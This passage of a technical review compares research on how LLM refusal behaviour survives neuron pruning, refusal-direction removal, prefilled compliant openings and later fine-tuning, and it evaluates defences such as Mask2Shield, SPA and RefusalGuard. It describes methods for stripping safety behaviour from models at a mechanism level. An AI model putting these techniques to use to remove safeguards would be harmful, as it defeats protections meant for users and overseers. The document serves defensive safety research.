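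Further RLHF reduced Llama 3.2 3B's harmful answers from 176 to 22, almost as large a reduction as SafeNeuron achieved. This counts against the view that output supervision always concentrates safety in a few neurons. However, the same kind of training had hardly any effect on Qwen 14B.

The Llama result also depends on how the test ranks neurons. Xie and colleagues repeated the test using gradient-based and Wanda-score rankings instead, and separately removed a single refusal direction.

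| Training | Qwen 7B, gradient | Qwen 7B, Wanda | Qwen 7B, direction | Llama 3B, gradient | Llama 3B, Wanda | Llama 3B, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 238 | 87 | 299 | 305 | 303 | 133 |
| Further RLHF | 235 | 64 | 295 | 305 | 304 | 55 |
| SafeNeuron | 184 | 49 | 295 | 304 | 303 | 113 |
| Distributed Safety Alignment | 9 | 4 | 289 | 15 | 9 | 17 |

With either of the other two rankings, the Llama model with further RLHF gave harmful answers to more than 300 of the 313 requests, as did the original. Refusal evidently still depended on a small group of neurons after RLHF, which may only have moved it out of the group that the main test selects. SafeNeuron has the same problem in this model, where its harmful answers rise from 20 in the main test to 304 and 303 with the other rankings.

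The starting figure of 176 is also in some doubt. Ying and colleagues ran a closely related test on the original Llama 3.2 3B and counted 236 harmful answers. For Gemma 7B, they counted 210, while Xie and colleagues report 62. Yet both papers give the same figures for further RLHF and SafeNeuron, and Ying and colleagues copied theirs from the SafeNeuron paper. If Xie and colleagues did the same, some rows of their comparison come from different runs. Most of the differences between Distributed Safety Alignment and the rest are too large for this to explain.

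### The intervention or the extra refusal training?

All these methods also train the model further to refuse, which could explain part of the improvement. Ying and colleagues most clearly separate the effect of this extra training from the effect of spreading safety over more neurons. They repeated Mask2Shield's training with no units switched off, and again with the same number of randomly chosen units switched off. The table shows how many of 313 answers were harmful after pruning.

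| Model | Original | No units off | Random units off | Chosen units off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 253 | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 236 | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 260 | 225 | 217 | 4 |

The last three columns use the same loss, so the choice of units must account for nearly all of the difference. The random version fits the example with neurons A and B, since a random selection usually leaves most of the existing refusal mechanism intact and the other neurons then have little to learn. Ordinary refusal training still helped, most of all in Llama, where it halved the number of harmful answers.

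Xie and colleagues' own comparison, however, suggests that most of the improvement comes from plain supervised fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5 7B, plain supervised fine-tuning and the versions with only one kind of damage all left between 21 and 38 harmful answers after pruning, against 9 for the full method and 279 for the original model. Plain fine-tuning therefore removed at least 241 harmful answers, and the deliberate damage removed at most another 29. The comparison with SafeNeuron and further RLHF, taken alone, would make the damage seem far more effective.

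The amount of refusal training may explain the disagreement. Xie and colleagues trained on 2,000 harmful requests for three passes, while Ying and colleagues trained on 600 for four passes and with much smaller training steps, though the two studies used different optimisers. Perhaps enough refusal training strengthens many neurons even when nothing is switched off. But Xie and colleagues report only the main pruning test for their plain version, and given the Llama result, a low count on that test alone is weak evidence that safety has spread.

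The interaction between NeuronGuard's components is harder to explain. In Llama 3.1 8B, ASR after pruning was 89% for the undefended model and 71% with refusal training alone. Adding the loss with selected units switched off, but not the penalty that keeps output probabilities similar with and without those units, raised ASR to 78%. The full method lowered it to 4%, so the penalty was essential. One possible reason is that a refusal learned only with units switched off needn't resemble what the intact network does, whereas the penalty ties the two together.

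These comparisons separate where training intervenes from where it measures the loss, a distinction missing from the conjecture about hidden-state losses. Mask2Shield intervenes inside the network but still measures the loss on the output, and it made refusal much harder to prune. Labunets made refusal harder to remove along one direction without intervening inside the network, just by varying the first words of the refusals in the training data. So if a model trained with a hidden-state loss had widely spread safety, the place where the loss was measured would be only one possible explanation.

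### Comparisons with adversarial training

None of the four studies tested a model trained with circuit breakers. Gao and colleagues did test continuous adversarial training (CAT), which disturbs the token embeddings and trains the model to answer safely anyway. In their pruning test, the attack success rate in Llama 3.1 8B was 58% after CAT, 22% with SafeNeuron and 4% with NeuronGuard. In Falcon3 7B, CAT lowered the rate only from 81% to 66%. Training a model to withstand disturbed inputs seems to give it limited protection when particular neurons are removed.

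Coalson and Hong compared their method with CAT, latent adversarial training, and augmented refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. After training, they removed one refusal direction from each model, using two methods to find it. The table shows the average ASR.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
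| Original chat model | 65.0% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 52.0% |
| Augmented refusal training | 3.8% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 32.5% |
| CAT | 1.8% | 6.8% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.0% | 37.5% | 46.8% | 0.3% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 0.8% | 8.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Latent adversarial training nearly eliminated harmful answers in Gemma 2 9B but left ASR at 46.8% in the smaller Gemma. Augmented refusal training did better in three of the four models, although it doesn't intervene in the network. So disturbing the hidden states isn't necessary to reduce a model's dependence on one direction, and doesn't reliably do so.

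Augmented refusal training gets some of its robustness from refusing too much. After this training, the Llama 3 model answered only 26% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 60% after latent adversarial training and 92% after fail-closed alignment. Gemma 2 9B, which augmented refusal training protected least, still answered all of these harmless requests, and its resistance to disguised harmful prompts hardly changed.

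Two results for latent adversarial training on Llama 2 are hard to reconcile. Abbas and colleagues found that it concentrated refusal, and their model refused only 16.9% of requests once its refusal direction was removed. Coalson and Hong found harmful answers to just 5% of requests after the same removal. The measures differ, since an answer that doesn't refuse may still be harmless or incoherent, and the two models may have been trained with different perturbations. The structure of refusal may differ considerably between models trained this way.

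On disguised prompts, the average attack success rate against intact models was 1.6% for fail-closed alignment and 2.1% for latent adversarial training. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.051 after correction for multiple comparisons). The two methods therefore differ much less in their resistance to attack when the models are intact than when a direction has been removed.

### How closely do the tests resemble the training?

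A model trained to refuse without certain neurons should do well when a test removes similar ones, which makes the test less informative. All four studies reduce this problem by selecting what to remove afresh in the finished model instead of repeating the removals from training. Ying and colleagues also select neurons one way in training and other ways in testing. Their most independent test uses a different selection rule and removes neurons in five rounds. In this test, four Mask2Shield models ended with attack success rates between 0% and 6% on AdvBench requests, while the published average for undefended models is about 96%.

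The gradient and Wanda tests that Xie and colleagues describe as unseen were not fully held out, because their results helped justify the choice to switch off 8,000 neurons in training. It was the only setting they tried that kept harmful answers at 9 or fewer in each of the main, gradient and Wanda tests. Other settings do somewhat worse. With 15,000 neurons, for example, there are 31 harmful answers in the Wanda test instead of 4, still well below the original model's 87. The choice of setting therefore exaggerates the benefit but doesn't account for all of it.

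Repeated pruning is a harder test because each round targets the neurons that refusal currently depends on. After two more rounds on the Qwen 7B model from Distributed Safety Alignment, harmful answers rose from 9 to 38 and then 39. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues kept removing the currently dominant neurons until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. This took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the trained one. By this measure, training spread safety over about 44 times as many neurons, but these were still only 1.5% of the model's MLP neurons.

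Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with five rounds of removal. The attack success rate (ASR) was 83% on the undefended Llama 3.1 8B and 9% on the NeuronGuard model. This test closely resembles NeuronGuard's training because both select units with the same kind of linear classifier. Another test, more independent of that training, used small neural networks to find the units, and ASR was 75% without a defence and 5% with NeuronGuard.

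Heavy pruning also makes counts of harmful answers hard to interpret, because a broken model can't give useful harmful answers. When Ying and colleagues removed 5% of the units in a Mask2Shield version of Llama 3.2 1B, they counted 18 harmful answers, but only 68% of all its outputs were valid text. At 10%, none of the outputs was valid, but the classifier still labelled 16 as harmful. Low counts at that level don't measure safety, and the 16 must be mistakes by one of the two models that judged the outputs.

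Spreading refusal over more neurons doesn't necessarily spread it over more directions, and the neuron-level tests don't measure this. After Distributed Safety Alignment, Qwen 7B gave at most 9 harmful answers in the main, gradient and Wanda tests, but 289 when Xie and colleagues removed a single refusal direction. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same training did protect against the removal of a direction, reducing harmful answers from 133 to 17.

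Training a model to keep refusing when directions are removed also seems to affect individual weights. Coalson and Hong removed individual safety-critical weights with Wei and colleagues' method, and compared the loss of refusal with the loss of general ability. Three of their four original models reached an ASR of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy. After fail-closed alignment, accuracy had to fall by about 19% before ASR passed 85%. This is better evidence than a count of safety-critical weights, but refusal may either have gained spare capacity or now share more weights with general ability.

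Redundant directions don't prevent every failure to refuse. Coalson and Hong also gave their models the opening words of a compliant answer and let them continue. Fail-closed alignment lowered the average ASR in this test from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama 3 8B remained between 83.5% and 87.5%, even though that model still refused almost every request after losing all ten directions. Its extra routes to refusal may do little once a reply is under way.

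## Does a wider spread make safety harder to lose in later fine-tuning?

A model that still refuses after pruning may stop refusing after later fine-tuning, because pruning deletes part of the model while fine-tuning adjusts all of it. Refusal may be easily lost because it depends on few weights, but this explanation holds only if fine-tuning removes refusal by changing those weights. If it does, holding them fixed should keep the model safe.

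### Freezing the safety-critical weights

Wei and colleagues tested this in 2024. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on up to 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. In each run they froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the rest. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
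|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 9.6% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 28.8% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48.1% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67.3% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The smallest frozen group was about three times the size of the set of weights whose deletion ends most refusals. It probably contained most of that set, because both consist of weights with high safety scores. Yet freezing it made no difference, and freezing more weights helped noticeably only with ten examples. Part of that benefit may come from training fewer weights, but no run froze randomly chosen weights to check this.

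Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the frozen weights. With two-thirds of the model frozen, more than 2 billion weights can still change. Suppose a frozen chain of weights adds 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the score reaches 1. If fine-tuning changes a different weight so that another unit subtracts 0.5, the score drops to 0.5 and the model answers, even though no frozen weight has changed. Spreading the original contribution over ten frozen weights would not help, because the other unit would still subtract 0.5. Changes in earlier layers can also alter the inputs that frozen weights receive.

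### Training only the weights that matter least

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* reports much better protection with Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), which ranks weights by the paper's own score, Expected Safety Impact, and trains only the lowest-scoring 10%. The tests used chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, each fine-tuned for 1,000 steps on math problems, news classification or medical questions.

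With SPA, ASR rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on HarmBench and by 1.7 to 2.0 points on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. The paper's abstract gives the loss of safety as under 1%, which is roughly right for HarmBench but too low for WildJailbreak. Training a random 10% of the weights instead raised ASR by 8.8 to 11.4 points on HarmBench and by 15.3 to 17.8 points on WildJailbreak. The models learned their tasks about equally well either way. Llama 3's accuracy in mathematics, for example, rose from 71.1% to 78.0% with SPA and to 77.8% with random weights.

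The two experiments are similar in that Wei and colleagues' strictest run trained only the lowest-scoring third of the weights, and SPA trains only the lowest-scoring tenth. Training fewer weights may help preserve safety, but the results from training a random tenth show that it isn't enough by itself.

Wei and colleagues' scores may themselves explain more, because both estimate the effect of deleting a weight, whereas fine-tuning only changes its value. A weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 10 has a SNIP score of 0.01, and a weight of 1 with a gradient of 0.1 has a score of 0.1. If training moves both by 0.01, the loss changes by about 0.1 through the small weight and 0.001 through the large one. Freezing the weights with the highest SNIP scores would therefore protect the large weight before the small one, which is more dangerous to leave free. Expected Safety Impact has less of this problem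 because it uses a weight's standard deviation instead of its size.

Wei and colleagues also rank weights within each row of a matrix, so some weights in every row remain trainable. SPA's ranking covers the whole model and could leave entire matrices untouched.

The data and tests differ too. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to follow all kinds of instructions, which may push it towards compliance more than training it to classify news does. Wei and colleagues count any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. The SPA tests count a reply only if another model gives it the worst of five harmfulness ratings, so they can miss a decline from firm refusals to partly harmful answers.

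SPA's advantage over random selection is good evidence that the choice of weights matters. It doesn't show that protecting a small safety-critical set is enough, because SPA freezes 90% of the model. The comparison also lacks a run with all weights trained, so it is unclear how much safety the model would normally lose when fine-tuned on these tasks. SPA computes its gradients before fine-tuning, so the ranking may become less accurate as training continues.

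### Protecting directions instead of single weights

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that single weights are the wrong thing to freeze. Their method, WSR-Tune, collects the inputs that a weight matrix W receives while the model processes harmful requests and refusals. It finds the main directions among those inputs, puts them in the columns of a matrix U, and rewrites the weights as

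W̃ = WU

The rewritten layer can still compute exactly the same outputs. The method scores each number in W̃ by the size of its gradient on refusals, freezes the highest-scoring ones and trains the others.

Suppose one row of W is (1, 1), and harmful requests always produce the input (1, 1), so the output is 2. If the first weight is frozen and training changes the second to 0, the output falls to 1. The row can also be written as a(1, 1) + b(1, −1), with a = 1 and b = 0. If a is frozen and training raises b to 1, the row becomes (2, 0), but its output on (1, 1) is still 2. Both cases freeze one number out of two, but only freezing a protects the response to harmful requests.

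Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches in a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on another task. The scores are averages over direct requests and three kinds of automated attack, and a lower score means a safer model.

| What was frozen | Attack score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.84 |
| 10% of ordinary weights | 33.95 |
| 30% of ordinary weights | 21.44 |
| 50% of ordinary weights | 18.43 |
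| 10% of rewritten weights | 14.67 |

Freezing 10% of the weights in the rewritten form protected the model better than freezing 50% of the ordinary weights. Freezing ordinary weights also worked much better for Kim and colleagues than for Wei and colleagues, who used a model of the same family and size. This fits the explanation about scores, because Kim and colleagues rank weights by gradient alone, but the two studies also used different tasks and attacks.

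Kim and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion to Wei and colleagues about why safety is fragile. They argue that information about safety is spread across many ordinary weights, so an update almost anywhere can overwrite some of it. Both accounts could be true of the same model, since deleting a few weights may end refusal while small changes to many others also weaken it. But if Kim and colleagues are right, spreading safety over more weights could make it harder to protect.

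### Is refusal erased or overruled?

Guo and colleagues studied what ordinary fine-tuning does inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave some versions extra refusal training, which lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning all of Llama's weights on 100 Alpaca examples raised ASR to 75.4% in the version without extra training, 85.7% in the version trained on 256 extra safety examples, and 59.6% in the version trained on about 10,000. ASR still reached 53% to 71% when they picked the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, so a few unlucky examples did not cause the rise.

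Under the proposed output-routing account, a fine-tuned model still represents the harm in a request and still produces a signal to refuse, but in the late layers that signal no longer determines the reply. The evidence for this account comes from three kinds of measurement.

One measure is sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher information on refusals. After training on the 100 examples, sharpness fell in the middle layers' MLP output matrices but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix. In a comparison model trained on science questions, it rose only about 1.2-fold in the last layer.

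These figures show where refusal became more sensitive to weight changes, which may not be where the weights moved furthest. Some of the rise in sharpness, like the drop during safety training, may only reflect a change in how likely refusals are, so the difference between layers is more convincing than the size of the rise. Because the sharpness appeared after fine-tuning, it can't easily explain why the model was fragile beforehand, when refusal was unusually insensitive to small weight changes.

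Another measurement, the logit lens, which Rosati and colleagues used with RepNoise, applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state at every layer. Guo and colleagues subtracted the highest score among a set of compliance tokens from the highest score among a set of refusal tokens. In the safe model, this margin was positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the margin never became positive. For example, if the refusal score fell from 12 to 11 while the compliance score rose from 9 to 14, the refusal signal would be nearly intact, but the model would still comply.

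This is the best evidence that refusal is outweighed. It also shows a limit of a wider spread. Having many neurons contribute to the refusal score protects refusal if some of them stop working, but not if training raises the compliance score above the refusal score.

Guo and colleagues then tested which layers caused the change by copying activations between the safe and fine-tuned models, one layer at a time, and measuring how much of the gap between the two models' margins each copy closed. Copying the safe model's last-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the margin, and the reverse copy made the safe model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the change. The result doesn't establish this, because copying the last layer's residual stream reproduces nearly all of the other model's margin whichever layers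 caused the change. The missing 3.1% presumably comes from differences in the final normalisation and output matrix. Copying the weights of the last MLPs would be a better test.

Refusal was also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 safety examples did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each reply with "I'm sorry" changed no weights but lowered ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. The prefix result is limited evidence that safety training survived, because even models without safety training tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. Still, the larger effect in the second version suggests that more of its safety training had survived.

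Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as comparatively mild, a description that fits Qwen better than Llama. The table shows results for Llama with about 10,000 extra safety examples. Before fine-tuning, this model had an ASR of 0% and an MMLU score of 63.1%. The ASAM method favours solutions where small weight changes hardly affect the loss.

| Training method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
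|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| All weights with ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

Training all of Llama's weights on 100 examples lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, on a test where guessing gives 25%. After 5,000 examples, it had little measurable knowledge left. Llama's loss of refusal was therefore part of broader damage, and the method that damaged the model least also preserved refusal best. Qwen's loss was much more selective. The same 100 examples raised its ASR from 0% to 67.5% but lowered its MMLU score only from 73.7% to 68.7%.

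### Why changes to hidden states can be reversed

RepNoise resists harmful retraining, which shows that the effects of hidden-state training can last, but standard RMU is much easier to undo. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on directions in the activations. They study removing knowledge, so their results apply to refusal only indirectly.

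They collected the MLP outputs of Llama 3.1 8B on the text to be forgotten and found the directions along which those outputs vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor components. The researchers then removed the knowledge, retrained the model on 80% of the forgotten material, and tested it on the other 20%. For each component they calculated

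recovery = (activation after unlearning − activation after retraining) / (activation after unlearning − original activation)

If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along some direction and retraining brings it back to 9, recovery is 7/8. Unlearning changed the dominant components most, and retraining reversed those changes most completely, often by more than 90%. This held for both RMU and losses computed on output tokens.

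Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate rule for a component with variance σ² after T steps of retraining, where c is a constant:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

With cT = 3, a component with a variance of 1 recovers by 95%, and one with a variance of 0.01 recovers by 3%. Related examples share the dominant components, so their gradients add up there. Minor components depend more on the individual example, and the gradients partly cancel there. The derivation assumes that the model behaves almost linearly near its starting weights. This assumption becomes less accurate as the weights move further from them.

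Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation direction and the strongest components from an activation before computing a hidden-state loss such as RMU's forget term. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with an earlier method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table gives accuracy after unlearning and after retraining. NPO is an unlearning method derived from DPO.

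| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Gradient ascent (output loss) | 25.1%, then 57.0% | 29.0%, then 69.0% | 46.1%, then 64.0% |
| NPO (output loss) | 23.9%, then 57.1% | 25.9%, then 66.7% | 27.9%, then 63.4% |
| RMU | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 33.0%, then 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8%, then 53.9% | 28.0%, then 48.7% | 30.8%, then 54.9% |
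| RMU with CIR | 28.0%, then 50.5% | 27.9%, then 47.6% | 30.7%, then 37.4% |
| RMU with both | 31.7%, then 43.3% | 32.2%, then 39.5% | 31.7%, then 33.7% |

RMU resisted retraining clearly better than the output losses only in biology. It had also lowered the MMLU score much further there, to 45.5%, compared with 56.1% for gradient ascent. On the other two subjects, it resisted retraining about as poorly as the output losses did. Computing a loss on hidden states is evidently not enough to make its effects last.

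MCU alone hardly helped RMU on cybersecurity or biology. One likely reason is that a loss aimed at minor components can still produce weight updates that change the dominant ones. When CIR also filtered the updates, adding MCU lowered accuracy after retraining by about 4 to 8 points.

A controlled comparison gives better evidence that the directions matter. Xiao and colleagues used another hidden-state loss with CIR and removed the same number of dominant, middling or random directions from the activations. After retraining, accuracy on cybersecurity was 31.6% with the dominant directions removed, 36.9% with the middling ones and 37.6% with random ones. In biology the figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. But MCU was not always the best addition. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation, from which ASAM derives, to the same loss and CIR left accuracy on cybersecurity at only 28.5%.

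Refusal seems to conflict with the rule above. It can depend on a direction that accounts for little of the activations' variation, so changes along that direction should be hard to reverse, yet fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples can end most refusals. Both can be true if fine-tuning mostly leaves the refusal signal alone and strengthens compliance. Ordinary examples all train the model to open with a helpful reply, so their gradients may all push it toward compliance even when their subjects are unrelated.

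### Preserving the refusal geometry

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect a group of refusal directions while a model learns a new task. They began by measuring how those directions changed when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on a few harmful examples. Activations on harmful requests had a smaller and smaller part along the original refusal directions. The directions themselves also moved, which Asif and Amiri measure by

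drift = 1 − ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖* / k

where B₀ and Bₜ hold the k refusal directions before and during fine-tuning, and ‖·‖* is the sum of the singular values. If two planes share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, the drift is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A further measure is the share of each training update that falls along the refusal directions. For an update of (3, 4), with refusal along the first coordinate, it is 3/5. Drift and this share both rose as ASR rose. The timing fits the idea that damage to these directions weakens refusal, but doesn't prove it, since both could follow from training the model to comply.

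RefusalGuard leaves all the original weights frozen and trains small modules that edit the hidden states at chosen layers. Besides the task loss, it has a penalty on the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions:

penalty = ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

Here h is the original activation, h̃ is the edited one, and P keeps only the part along the refusal directions. In the example above, an edit of (3, 4) has a penalty of 9 and an edit of (0, 4) has none. Asif and Amiri report that the attack success rates of Llama, Gemma and Qwen stayed close to those of the original models, and that results on the new tasks were competitive.

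The penalty can't prevent every kind of damage. Asif and Amiri cite earlier evidence that perpendicular directions can still influence one another, and later layers may cause an edit that looks harmless to weaken refusal. An edit could also strengthen compliance without affecting the refusal directions, the kind of failure Guo and colleagues describe.

RefusalGuard, SPA and WSR-Tune also work only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses them. They help a developer who wants to keep a model safe while adapting it, but someone else can download the original weights and train them without these constraints. Protection from RepNoise and circuit breakers has to survive training that does nothing to preserve it, which is harder to achieve.

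### Spread, depth or direction

Of the three, direction is the best-supported predictor of what survives later fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues froze 10% of the values in both forms of the weights, and Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of directions in each arm of their controlled comparison, so protecting more of the model cannot explain either result.

The number of layers involved predicts less well how safety survives later fine-tuning. HARC's loss covered more layers than representation rerouting's, but harmful retraining undid HARC's safety training sooner. RepNoise's effect depended more on which layers could change than on how many.

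The evidence that a wider spread protects refusal is weaker still. Wei and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can lose refusal even when the weights that refusal depended on stay fixed, and Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest how. Spreading refusal over more weights might still help if it also moved refusal into directions that ordinary tasks rarely disturb. The protection would then come from those directions, which a count of safety-critical weights does not measure.
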